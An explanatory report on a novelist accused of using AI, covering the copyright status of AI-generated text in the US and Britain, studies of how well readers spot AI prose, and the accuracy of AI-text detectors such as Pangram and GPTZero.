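Instructions to a model, called prompts, are not enough to make someone an author. The Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. Gemini supplied the cat's breed and pose, which the prompt hadn't specified, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. In the Office's view, revising a prompt many times only produces more chance results, and the effort is irrelevant because copyright doesn't reward hard work.

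This point is contested. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the U.S. Copyright Office that a person should count as the author if their instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception. The disagreement is about how much control the user has over the output. A novelist's ten-page outline, for example, may fix every event in a chapter but leave the model to write nearly all the sentences. The Office accepts that future systems might give users enough control to change its answer, but found that the systems of early 2025 did not.

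An author can still own part of a model's output. If a novelist has a model convert their own first-person story to the third person, they keep the rights in any original expression that remains recognisable. The same should apply when a model makes a novelist's paragraph more suspenseful.

An author can also claim copyright in edits to generated text if the edits are creative enough. Retelling a scene from the landlady's point of view, with new dialogue, would probably qualify, but changing "corpse" to "body" would not. Copyright can also cover a creative arrangement of generated text, though picking the best of four drafts of a chapter does not count as one.

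### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

The leading court case involved a much simpler situation than a partly generated novel. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system called the Creativity Machine, which produced a picture titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He applied to register the picture with the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal district court upheld the refusal.

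On 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, affirmed that decision, holding that the Copyright Act requires a human being to author a work "in the first instance". The judges relied partly on other provisions of the Act that make little sense if the author can be a machine. For example, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children.

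On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. It gave no reasons, as Bomboy (2026) noted in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal leaves the appeals ruling in place but doesn't mean the justices agreed with it. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) describes the question of AI authorship as "unaddressed" by the Supreme Court.

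The ruling is of limited use to a publisher that suspects a manuscript contains AI writing, because Thaler named a machine as the only author, while a novelist who used a model would name themselves and point to the chapters they wrote. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the decision but predicts that its practical effect will be "thin".

### *Allen v. Perlmutter*

Jason Allen's case tests how much a person's instructions to an AI count toward copyright. Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won first place in a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He told the Copyright Office he had entered prompts at least 624 times before he got an image he liked, which he then touched up in Photoshop and enlarged.

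The Copyright Office offered to consider registering Allen's own changes if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image. He declined, the Office refused the application, and in September 2024 he sued in federal court in Colorado. Allen argues that an artist can adopt accidental results as his own. He cites a 1951 appeals decision about engravings of old paintings, in which the judges suggested that an engraver could copyright a variation caused by bad eyesight or a clap of thunder.

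The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) replies that the 1951 passage is about an engraver's own slips, whereas Midjourney produced nearly everything in Allen's image. It also compares Allen to a publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to a public-domain novel. The publisher can register the additions but has to disclaim the novel.

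The law firm McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still open on 7 July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no decision appears to have followed. If Allen wins, novelists who direct a model closely may gain a claim to some generated chapters. Either way, they will own the chapters they wrote themselves, since the government has never disputed that kind of claim. According to the government's brief, there are thousands of registrations for works created using AI.

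### A novel with 20,000 generated words

Suppose a crime novel has 90,000 words in 30 chapters, and the author wrote 70,000 of those words alone. A model drafted four whole chapters, 12,000 words, from one-paragraph instructions, and the author kept them unchanged. The model also drafted 8,000 words in scattered scenes, which the author rewrote heavily. Generated text makes up about 22 per cent of the book, counting the rewritten scenes.

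| Part of the novel | Words | At registration | What a copyist could take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the author wrote alone | 70,000 | Claim | Ideas and facts, plus short quotations where fair use allows |
| Four chapters the model wrote | 12,000 | Exclude | Most of the wording |
| Scenes the author rewrote | 8,000 | Claim the author's changes and exclude the rest | Surviving machine wording, if the copyist can identify it |
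| Choice and order of the material | None of its own | Claim | The general idea of the structure |

The disclaimer is short. On the U.S. Copyright Office's standard form, the author could claim "text and arrangement of human-written and AI-generated text" and exclude "some text generated by artificial intelligence". The Office says applicants needn't list their tools or work out exact proportions. It has not published a word count below which a novelist can skip the disclaimer, but 20,000 words is clearly over any sensible threshold.

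The disclaimer is so brief that the public record wouldn't show which four chapters the model wrote. A copyist who reprinted the whole novel would infringe the copyright in the other 26 chapters. A copyist who guessed the right four could probably reprint most of their wording, but wouldn't have the novel's beginning or end. If those four chapters feature a detective whom the author developed in detail elsewhere, the copyist may still be copying a protected character.

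The publisher has a bigger problem if the author hides that some chapters were generated and the registration claims all the text. Someone sued for copying the book can demand the author's drafts and chatbot records and use them to challenge the registration. Under U.S. Copyright Office guidance, a court may disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information and the Office would have refused the application had it known. A publisher that filed in good faith could answer that it didn't know about the generated text, but the defendant might argue that the author's knowledge is what counts. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's material.

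The author's 70,000 words would still be under copyright if the publisher lost the registration, because copyright in them never depended on registration. The publisher could correct the record or apply again, but it might have to do so during a lawsuit, while a rival edition or film was already making money.

### What a film studio would ask

A studio that buys a novel wants the exclusive right to adapt it, and its lawyers check the chain of title, the documents that show how each right passed from the author to the seller. A registration certificate helps because it creates a presumption that the person named owns the rights it covers. If the certificate includes a disclaimer, some of the text falls outside that presumption, so the lawyers would want to know which scenes are affected.

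A studio would be most interested in the characters and incidents, since a screenwriter will replace most of the prose. If the killer appears only in the four generated chapters, a rival producer could probably use him as those chapters describe him, and the studio would have trouble stopping it. The studio would be in a much better position if the killer was introduced in a chapter the author wrote alone. It would also ask whether an editor or ghostwriter owns any of the text, and whether the AI company's terms let the author use its output commercially.

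Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so producers can use some of what attracts them to a novel without buying the rights. Anyone could make a series about a fixer who cleans up crime scenes, regardless of how Falade wrote his book. The studio would also own the new material its human screenwriters added. A partly generated novel could therefore still support a valuable series, though the studio might pay less for it or ask the author to replace certain scenes first.

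### Britain and other countries

Copyright protection can change when an agent sells the book abroad. Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects computer-generated works with no human author. It treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author, and protection lasts 50 years. If the model wrote the four chapters in 2026, they could have copyright in Britain until the end of 2076 but not in the United States.

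A British publisher shouldn't rely heavily on this protection. When the British government reviewed the rule in 2022, it found no case that had applied it to AI. It is unclear whether the novelist or the company that built the model makes the "arrangements" for a generated chapter. Lawyers also disagree about whether text with no human author can be original, which British copyright otherwise requires of a literary work. The government kept the rule in 2022, then asked about it again in a consultation that opened in December 2024. Anyone buying British rights should check what followed, because Parliament could narrow or remove the protection.

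Other countries also weigh a user's instructions differently, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man owned an image he had made with more than 150 prompts and later adjustments, which is close to what Allen is arguing in Colorado. Under Japanese guidelines, the number of attempts is a factor, but the U.S. office considers it irrelevant. Most European Union governments said in 2024 that AI output could qualify for copyright only if the human contribution was significant. An agent selling a partly AI-generated novel in a dozen countries could therefore be offering slightly different rights in each.

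### Whether copyright explains the withdrawal

SmarterArticles makes the strongest case that Falade lost the deal because of copyright. It argues that a publisher paying seven figures buys an exclusive right, and that such a right "with unknown holes in it may not be worth anything". Film Stories describes the industry's caution as practical rather than moral. As a warning, it mentions *Night of the Living Dead*, the 1968 horror film that anyone could sell on DVD because its distributor left off the copyright notice.

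The comparison with *Night of the Living Dead* works only for a novel that is almost entirely generated, because the film lost its copyright completely and everyone in the business knew it. If a publisher's bestseller were fully generated and the facts came out, a rival could print a cheap edition, and the publisher could protect little beyond the cover and its own editors' more creative changes. In the worked example, a rival could lawfully copy only four of the 30 chapters. Pirate websites are a more common threat, but they copy even books that are fully protected by copyright.

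A publisher worried only about copyright could also fix the problem quickly. At 1,000 words a day, the author in the example could replace the four generated chapters in 12 working days. The author would have to write the new chapters from scratch, because light edits to the model's draft would earn little protection. That is a short delay for a book worth more than two million dollars, and Minotaur didn't plan to publish Falade's novel until 2028.

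But this remedy works only if the author accurately identifies the generated passages. If nobody trusts the author's account, the publisher can't tell which chapters need replacing or what to disclaim. SmarterArticles is right that such uncertainty lowers a book's value. Copyright may have made the agents' doubts more expensive, especially for the television sale, where buyers look closely at ownership. But the agents gave their loss of confidence as their reason, and the copyright explanation comes from commentators.

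Other commercial worries don't depend on how many words a model wrote. A publisher can own the copyright in every chapter a person wrote and still face angry readers who feel deceived about the rest. It also has to keep its other authors, some of whom may have signed the open letter against machine-made books. Hachette's cancellation of *Shy Girl* a few months earlier had shown bidders how public such a dispute could become. Europa would never have owned the copyright in Falade's novel, but it had to protect its reputation with editors.

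These reasons probably mattered more than the risk of a rival edition. They would apply even to a book with only a few generated pages, where the loss of copyright would be negligible. They also give a publisher reason to drop a book that is entirely the author's own work if it expects the public not to believe that.

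## What editors and readers can tell from the page

The suspicion about Falade's novel began when an editor read it. Europa ran no detector, so as far as outsiders can tell, the editor had only the prose to go on. Editors judge sentences for a living, so it seems reasonable to expect them to recognise a machine's. Experiments suggest that some readers can recognise some kinds of AI writing, but the main studies have not asked editors to judge a whole novel.

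### Christie, Sayers and GPT-4.1

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to Falade's genre in *Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing*. They cut twelve old detective novels, six by Agatha Christie and six by Dorothy L. Sayers, into 8,068 passages of about 100 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then rewrote every passage, keeping the key details and the length but changing the structure. For example, one of Sayers's characters calls a maid "a terrible crockery-smasher", which the model changed to "had a habit of breaking dishes".

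The researchers showed 119 people five pairs of passages. Each pair had one passage by a person and one by the model, and participants had 90 seconds to pick the model's. They got 297 of 595 judgements right, or 49.9 per cent, about what they would have scored by guessing. In an earlier version of the experiment, 19 people scored 55 per cent.

Simple computer programs did far better. The researchers trained five of them to sort passages by the words they contained, ignoring word order, and the programs got between 93 and 98 per cent right. The main clue was GPT-4.1's frequent use of synonyms, such as "remarked" or "responded" where the novelists wrote "said". It also used more American expressions and removed most of the French. The word "exited" appeared 61 times in the rewrites used for training and never in the originals. A single "remarked" proves nothing, but a program can add up many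 such differences within a passage, which is hard for a reader to do by eye.

The experiment doesn't support the conclusion SmarterArticles draws from it, that someone who reads closely for a living "performs at chance". The paper doesn't describe the participants as editors, and only a few were native English speakers. They also seem to have judged the same five pairs, so one or two unusual passages could have changed the total a lot.

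The comparison also favoured the software over the people. The programs had been trained on more than 11,000 labelled passages, all from the same novels and the same model, while the people had no practice. Some of what the programs learned would be useless on a manuscript from 2026, such as that Christie's generation wrote "to-day" while GPT-4.1 writes "today".

An 80,000-word novel gives an editor about 800 times as much text as those participants had in a single passage. Some habits show only at that length, such as a gesture that every character makes when nervous. GPT-4.1's task was also easier than writing a novel, because it was reworking scenes by two accomplished writers and could keep their characters and clues. The experiment is therefore most relevant to a novelist who puts finished chapters through a model, and it suggests that most people wouldn't notice the rewriting from a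 single paragraph.

### Readers who work with chatbots

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in Amazon reviews, summarises several other experiments with ordinary readers, which had similar results. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants judged whether short self-introductions were written by a person or a model, and were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. With poetry, readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated the machine's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

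*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found a small group of readers who are much better at spotting AI writing. The researchers paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles from American newspapers and magazines, mixed with articles that language models had written for the same headlines. Four readers who never used language models, or didn't use them for writing, correctly labelled 57 per cent of the AI articles. They also mislabelled about 52 per cent of the human articles as AI, so they did little better than guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

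Five readers who often used models for writing judged 300 articles. The majority vote was wrong on one, an AI article that it classed as human. It mistook none of the 150 human articles for AI, although with a sample of that size the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 2 per cent.

Malin Hay has argued on the London Review of Books blog that literary editors may be the worst equipped to spot AI text. Liberal England (2026), a British blog, quotes the post, which relies on this study. The study gives the argument some support, since skill with prose evidently wasn't enough to make someone good at spotting AI text. Three of the four weak readers worked with words, one as a writer, another in transcription and editing, and the third as a tutor, copywriter and author.

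But regular use of a chatbot didn't guarantee that someone could spot AI writing. To find four of their five experts, Russell and colleagues tested ten freelancers who had all edited AI text and had a background in writing or editing. Five failed a short trial on difficult articles, and another failed the full test. A publisher that wants a reliable reader has to test people on texts whose origin it knows, rather than pick the colleague who uses ChatGPT most.

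Even the experts sometimes made large errors individually. One wrongly labelled 30 per cent of the human articles as AI-written in a round where the AI articles came from Claude, a model that reader had never used. Another identified only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-Pro, then a new OpenAI model, after taking slang and contractions as signs of a human author. When the researchers told o1-Pro to write in a more human way, that reader identified none. The other experts outvoted these mistakes. As far as the public knows, the editor who first questioned Falade's book judged it alone, with no panel to confirm or correct the decision.

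The researchers also tried fiction, in a pilot with 30 stories from Reddit and 30 written by a model. The four weaker readers caught 62.5 per cent of the AI stories, a little better than they did with articles. Superficial differences helped them, since people on Reddit type in capitals and write "u" for "you". A novel that an agent has already handled won't have these differences. The expert readers might do as well with a crime novel as they did with journalism, but the study didn't test that, and the models have improved a great deal since.

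A publisher could use the same method when an editor has doubts about a crime novel. It could give five tested readers a set of chapters, some from that novel, some from human crime novels they haven't read, and some that a current model wrote from a similar outline. The readers would work separately, without knowing which book was under suspicion. If most of them flagged the doubtful chapters and left the human ones alone, the publisher would have stronger evidence than the editor's doubts. It would still have to watch for shared prejudices, because five readers who all distrust dashes could all wrongly flag a human writer who uses them.

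### Forty-six dashes

According to SmarterArticles, Falade says a journalist ran his book through detection software without his consent, and that the resulting report listed 46 em dashes and 18 "not X, but Y" constructions. These are the only public figures on the manuscript's style. SmarterArticles doesn't name the journalist or the software, and the report doesn't appear to be public, so the only source for the counts is Falade's description of it.

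An em dash is the long dash that writers use for an interruption or an aside. In a "not X, but Y" sentence, the writer rejects one description and offers another, as in "It was not a scream but a laugh". Hay lists both as familiar signs of AI fiction. Both are far older than computers. Shakespeare used the second in *Julius Caesar*, where Brutus explains his part in killing Caesar with "Not that I loved Caesar less, but that I loved Rome more."

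A raw count means little without the length of the text. The length of Falade's manuscript isn't public, and neither is the amount of it that the software examined. The table shows how much the length matters.

| Length of the text examined | Em dashes per 1,000 words | "Not X, but Y" per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 words (an excerpt) | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| 60,000 words | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| 80,000 words | 0.58 | 0.23 |
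| 100,000 words | 0.46 | 0.18 |

If the software examined a whole novel of 80,000 words, an em dash would appear about every 1,700 words, or roughly once in six pages, and a "not X, but Y" sentence about every 4,400 words. Few readers would notice either habit at these rates.

By comparison, a story that won a Commonwealth Short Story Prize in 2026 and then drew accusations of AI use has about 28 dashes in 3,385 words, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). That is about 8 per thousand words, or 14 times the rate in Falade's book if the book has 80,000 words. The accusation against the story is also disputed, so it isn't a benchmark for machine prose, but it does show the kind of density that leads readers to start counting dashes.

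Dash counts should be compared with those in human crime fiction, but nobody in the dispute seems to have published a measured rate for the genre. The Sayers extract about the crockery has two dashes in roughly 110 words, because a character keeps breaking off mid-sentence. GPT-4.1's rewrite also has two. One passage can't establish an average, but characters in crime novels often interrupt each other or stop before they say too much.

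A publisher could get a proper baseline in an afternoon by counting the dashes in 20 crime novels it released before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If most of them had more than 0.6 per thousand words, which seems likely, the count from Falade's manuscript would be no reason to suspect him. It would also be weak evidence that he didn't use AI, because anyone can remove dashes with a word processor's search function. Coral Hart, who generates novels in bulk, pays a proofreader to take out such signs of AI writing.

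Honest writers are changing their habits too. *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes* (Pal, 2026) describes people who rethink their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because polished writing can now be mistaken for a machine's. If these writers stop using dashes, and people hiding their use of AI delete them, dashes will soon be of little use for recognising AI writing. Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, expects the signs of AI writing to keep changing as the models develop, and thinks they may disappear.

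Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of signs of AI writing that critics of all kinds of writing now consult. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes the list's warnings that human writing shows the same features and that those involving punctuation may not apply outside Wikipedia. Anyone who checks an 80,000-word book against a long enough list will also find some of the signs, whoever wrote it. Before treating a sign as evidence, a book editor needs to know how often it appears in comparable novels written by people.

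### Metaphors, flat prose and plot

The other objections to the manuscript are harder to count. Citing the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, Illingworth (2026) lists three in *You Will Be Accused of Using AI*: "negative parallelism" (sentences such as "not X, but Y"), off-kilter metaphors and a flat prose style. Illingworth replies that these are criticisms of the writing, fit for a workshop or a two-star review, and that they describe plenty of published human work.

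This is right about the flat style, which is probably the weakest of the three signs. In the study of articles by Russell and colleagues, readers who couldn't detect AI tended to attribute anything in a neutral tone to it, so they wrongly accused many human writers. Suvanto's programs also identified GPT-4.1 partly by its decoration of plain sentences, which makes flatness a less convincing sign of AI. A thriller writer may choose plain prose because it keeps the story moving.

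The metaphors could be better evidence, but only if someone quoted them. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* describes a habit that the blogger Nostalgebraist identified in AI prose meant to impress, which is to join something abstract to something physical, as in "collect your griefs like stones in your pockets". A novelist might write that line once, but if a manuscript did the same thing on every other page, in the voices of a gangster, a widow and a police chief, an editor would have good reason to ask about it. The reports of Falade's off-kilter metaphors give no examples, so outsiders can't tell whether they follow this pattern or are simply strange.

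Plot may reveal AI writing better than style does, because it is harder to disguise. A writer can swap "remarked" for "said" in minutes, but changing how a story unfolds means rewriting it. 404 Media's *AI fiction is easy to detect because it's stupid and bad* reports on researchers who ignored style and compared how about 61,600 stories were built. The stories were around 5,000 words each, written by human authors and five language models. AI stories tended to explain their themes too much and keep to a single tidy plot line. Events in Claude's stories escalated too little, and GPT's stories used dream sequences too often.

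A program using only such features separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100, on a measure that accounts for both missed AI stories and false accusations. Each was a short story written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. If a novelist planned the plot alone and had a model write the scenes, the book would presumably have a human-looking structure but machine wording, and an editor who looked only at the plot would miss the AI writing.

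*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (2025) also found that statistics of style could distinguish human from AI fiction, with few overlaps. An editor still may not be able to see the difference, because many of the patterns that separate the groups are averages over thousands of words, and one human author may be far from the human average.

The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) compares accusing a text of being AI-written because it uses "delve" with attributing one to Jane Austen because it uses "imprudence". The newspaper had four companies' models write versions of its articles, and compared the models' habits with other journalism and hit novels to avoid mistaking its house style for human style. An editor could take the same precaution with a suspected novelist by reading something the author wrote before language models were available. Falade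 told The InSneider that he had manuscripts going back to 2017, and that detectors had flagged some of them as AI-generated. If he has the originals and can date them, an editor could check whether he was already writing flat sentences and odd metaphors. If he was, the style would be a much weaker reason for suspicion, but a difference would be harder to interpret, because a writer in his twenties can change a great deal in nine years.

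### What fourteen bids can show

Falade argued that the world's top publishers would not have joined the auction if his book "was really AI". The argument works only if an AI-written book is much less likely to attract bids than a human-written one, either because it would be worse or because editors would recognise it. The evidence on recognition is mixed, so the argument depends largely on whether an AI-written book would be worse.

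The most useful blind comparison is Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They asked three language models and writers who had studied on leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing for passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Readers saw a human and an AI passage side by side, without labels, and chose the better one. Some readers were MFA writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 were college-educated members of the public.

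When the models worked from instructions and examples, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human writing. On quality, they picked the AI passage about a quarter of the time. That figure comes from the study's odds ratio of 0.13, which is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. The general readers, by contrast, picked the AI passage about 57 per cent of the time.

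The researchers then gave ChatGPT further training, called fine-tuning, on the complete works of individual authors. After this, even the MFA readers chose the AI passage for quality 58 per cent of the time, and the general readers chose it 70 per cent of the time. The training and writing cost a median of $81 per author, which an amateur could afford.

This doesn't show that a machine could have written a novel worth two million dollars. A 450-word passage is too short to test whether a plot holds together, and Chakrabarty and colleagues said that the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent without human direction. They tested GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which are now old. The general readers also agreed little with one another, so their overall preference was an average of widely differing tastes.

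The experiment undermines the assumption that good judges would always turn down machine prose. An editor considering a commercial thriller also tries to predict what the public will enjoy, and in this experiment the public liked the AI passages more than the experts did. Falade's argument is much more persuasive against the idea that a chatbot produced the whole book from a few instructions than against the idea that a gifted storyteller let a model write some of the sentences. Editors could love the premise, the hero and the plot, all of which might be the author's own, and forgive or overlook the wording.

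Publishers have already bought books that later came under suspicion. A Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima names *Shy Girl* by Mia Ballard, which Hachette bought, and *Daggermouth*, a self-published dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe that Simon & Schuster acquired. Wolfe denies using AI, and Simon & Schuster stands by her. Neither case proves that an editor bought an AI-written novel. But if Ballard is right that someone who edited *Shy Girl* used AI, Hachette's editors either missed it or did not act on it when they bought the book.

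The fourteen bids are good evidence that the novel appealed to crime fiction editors. They are more convincing than praise because the editors offered large sums of their employers' money. The editors were betting that readers would want the book, and they had an agent's word about who wrote it.

A large auction should reassure a doubtful publisher only if manuscripts containing AI-generated text are less likely than human-written ones to attract one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the publisher starts with a one in five chance that a manuscript contains such text. If these manuscripts are half as likely to attract a large auction, the chance falls to one in nine after the bids come in. If both kinds are equally likely to attract one, it stays at one in five. Nobody has measured the real ratio between the two likelihoods.

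The fourteen bids also can't be counted as independent opinions about authorship, because publishers in an auction know they have rivals and may take the others' interest as a sign that the book is sound. The count leaves out every editor who read the manuscript and made no offer. Editors decline books for many reasons and don't always give them, so one who suspected AI writing could have declined without saying so.

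## Testing the text with detection software

Commercial detectors are now much better than most readers at telling human prose from a language model's. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best of them almost never flagged text written by a person alone, and they caught nearly all ordinary prose written entirely by a model. But these tests used short texts, not whole modern novels, and the results are harder to interpret when a person and a model both worked on the wording.

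### How a detector works

The older method measures how predictable a text is. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next, so a detector can run one over a finished passage and record the probability of each word that appears. After "The detective opened the", "door" would get a high probability and "piano" a low one. The detector combines these probabilities into a measure called perplexity, which is low when most of the words were probable. Machine prose tends to have low perplexity because a model mostly picks words with high probabilities.

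People can write predictably too. A plain thriller may have low perplexity, and so may any famous passage that appeared many times in the model's training data. Someone who wants to hide machine prose can raise its perplexity by asking for rarer words.

Pangram, the detector that appears most often in recent publishing disputes, is a classifier trained on texts whose origin is known. According to the company's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024), its makers pair human texts with machine texts of similar subject and length, so that the program learns differences in writing rather than topic. During training, the program predicts the origin of each text, and its settings change to reduce its errors. The makers then look for human texts that it still misclassifies, generate machine counterparts, and retrain it.

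The detection program Pangram splits any document over 400 words into smaller segments, scores each one, and combines the results, according to *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), a finance study that ran it on analysts' reports. A 90,000-word novel would have about 225 segments if each were 400 words long and they didn't overlap. At Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words, scanning the novel would cost $45.

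### What a score means

If someone says a novel is "60 per cent AI", the number could be the detector's confidence that a model wrote the book, the share of passages it flagged, or an estimate of how much a model changed the text. Pangram gives each passage a label, a confidence level and a score for AI assistance, so a single percentage is unclear unless the person quoting it explains what it measures.

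Scores from different detectors aren't comparable. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) calculated the threshold at which each detector best separated human from AI excerpts of novels. On scales that both run from 0 to 1, it was 0.0032 for OriginalityAI and 1.0 for Pangram. A score of 0.5 would count as AI on OriginalityAI and human on Pangram. With any detector, a higher threshold flags less human writing as AI but misses more AI text. A publisher should choose its threshold before it sees a book's score, so that wanting to publish or drop the book doesn't influence the choice.

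Edited text is the hardest to classify. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on collections of texts that count human writing as AI prose once a model has edited it, however lightly. The lightest edits in one collection changed a median of only 2 per cent of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a threshold. A chapter with a few machine corrections can therefore be correctly labelled "AI" under one definition and "human" under the other. The paper left Pangram out of that part of the comparison for this reason.

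On the same material, ProseLens, an academic detector, caught 94 per cent of the fully AI-generated texts, but only 46 per cent of those in which a model had written up, rewritten or polished a person's ideas. A low score is therefore much better evidence that a model did not generate the whole book than that a model did not revise it.

A detector analyzes only the final wording, so it can't show whether the author or a model wrote the first version, which is what Amazon's rule depends on. It also can't rule out that the author used a chatbot for research, because that leaves no generated wording to find. If the detector found no AI writing, that would fit Falade's account, but it would also fit a book whose author had thoroughly rewritten a machine's draft.

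### Tests by outside researchers

Jabarian and Imas ran the most relevant of the 2025 tests, because 1,000 of their 1,992 human passages were excerpts from novels. The excerpts were about 970 words each and came from English novels published before 2000. Four language models wrote passages with similar content and length. Pangram classified all the human and AI novel passages correctly. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 0.25 per cent of the human excerpts as AI and GPTZero 0.45 per cent, while RoBERTa, an older free detector, flagged 53 per cent.

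These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers tuned each threshold on the same passages they used for the test. When they set every threshold at 0.5 and included all kinds of text, Pangram still flagged no human passages but missed between 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of the AI ones, depending on the model. OriginalityAI missed 37 per cent of the passages by Claude Opus 4. The researchers also put the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" program that rewrites AI text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, but Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages.

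The novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly very old books, as did the books in Pangram's own 2024 test. A detector may distinguish a Victorian novelist from GPT-4.1 more easily than a present-day thriller writer from a present-day model.

In Chakrabarty and colleagues' blind comparison of contemporary literary passages, Pangram mostly gave a score of 0 to passages by writers from creative writing programmes and 1 to passages by AI. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model on one author's complete works, detectors flagged only 3 per cent of its output, compared with 97 per cent for models that worked from instructions. Detectors have changed since this 2025 result, but it shows that a cheap and fairly simple technique could defeat the detectors of the time.

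Desai and colleagues give the most recent figures, from November 2026. They pooled 24 public collections of texts, including news, essays and short stories. The texts averaged 751 words. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human texts in English, so its true false positive rate on similar texts is probably below about 0.03 per cent. It caught 97 per cent of the fully AI texts. One of the paper's twelve authors works for Pangram, so the test isn't fully independent.

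The same study found that ordinary chatbots can now detect AI writing. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97 per cent of the fully AI texts and wrongly flagged one human text in the 9,687. Older models were far worse. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose correctly only 55 per cent of the time on a smaller sample. A chatbot can also quote the sentences that led to its answer, which gives an editor something to check.

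Two studies with no stated link to Pangram also found few false positives. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period that the researchers treated as free of machine-generated text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human and 200 AI texts, though 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

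Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on essays submitted to an American master's programme between 2020 and 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. Each applicant wrote five essays. Pangram labelled at least one of them "AI" for an average of 0.3 per cent of applicants, and GPTZero did so for 0.8 per cent when the researchers counted only its high-confidence results. Pangram also has a "mixed" label for texts it classifies as written by both a person and a model. When the researchers counted that label too, Pangram wrongly flagged between 6 and 12 per cent of applicants, depending on the year.

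The "mixed" label may therefore need more caution than the "AI" label. A novelist who gets it could have kept some AI-generated wording, or could be in the same position as those applicants. The essays predate the latest versions of Pangram, and Isley and colleagues don't report which version they used, so the current rate could be lower.

Detectors can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4, with its usual labels, caught only 32 per cent of AI-written mathematical proofs when the text came from a PDF. Novels are very different from proofs, but a publisher shouldn't assume that an error rate measured on news articles also holds for a crime novel full of slang and broken dialogue.

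| Human texts in the test | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 excerpts from old novels | Pangram | None |
| The same excerpts | OriginalityAI | 0.25% |
| The same excerpts | GPTZero | 0.45% |
| Applicants with five essays each, "AI" label only | Pangram | 0.3% |
| The same applicants, "AI" or "mixed" label | Pangram | 6–12% |
| 20,100 web pages | Pangram 4 | 2 pages, or 0.01% |
| 9,687 texts of many kinds | Pangram 4.1 | None |

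Individual reports can sound much worse than this. Erin Niumata reports in *The $2.5 Million Question* that the newsletter writer Kathleen Schmidt ran her own writing through Pangram and it was rated 80 per cent AI, although she wrote every word herself. This may well be a false positive, but it doesn't show how often false positives happen, because writers whose work isn't flagged have little reason to publish the result.

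Two detectors can also disagree, as reportedly happened when Pangram flagged *Wild Horse Country* and two others did not. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles. Of the 500 that Pangram labeled as AI, GPTZero labeled 108 as human. Of the 500 that Pangram labeled as human, GPTZero labeled only 10 as AI or mixed. A second detector may therefore find nothing because it is less sensitive, so its result doesn't by itself disprove the first.

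### The makers' own figures

The companies report even lower error rates. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists their claims, including 99.98 per cent accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram 3.0 and 99.39 per cent accuracy for GPTZero's detector, a figure from a peer-reviewed paper by GPTZero. Pangram says that version 3.3, released in May 2026, has a false positive rate of 0.04 per cent and misses 0.14 per cent of AI texts.

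The outside tests broadly support the makers' figures for false positives, at least for the plain "AI" label, but give less support to their figures for missed texts. Desai and colleagues found that a later version of Pangram missed about 3 per cent of fully AI texts, more than 20 times the rate the company gave for version 3.3. The two tests used different material, and a company may unintentionally choose texts that suit its product.

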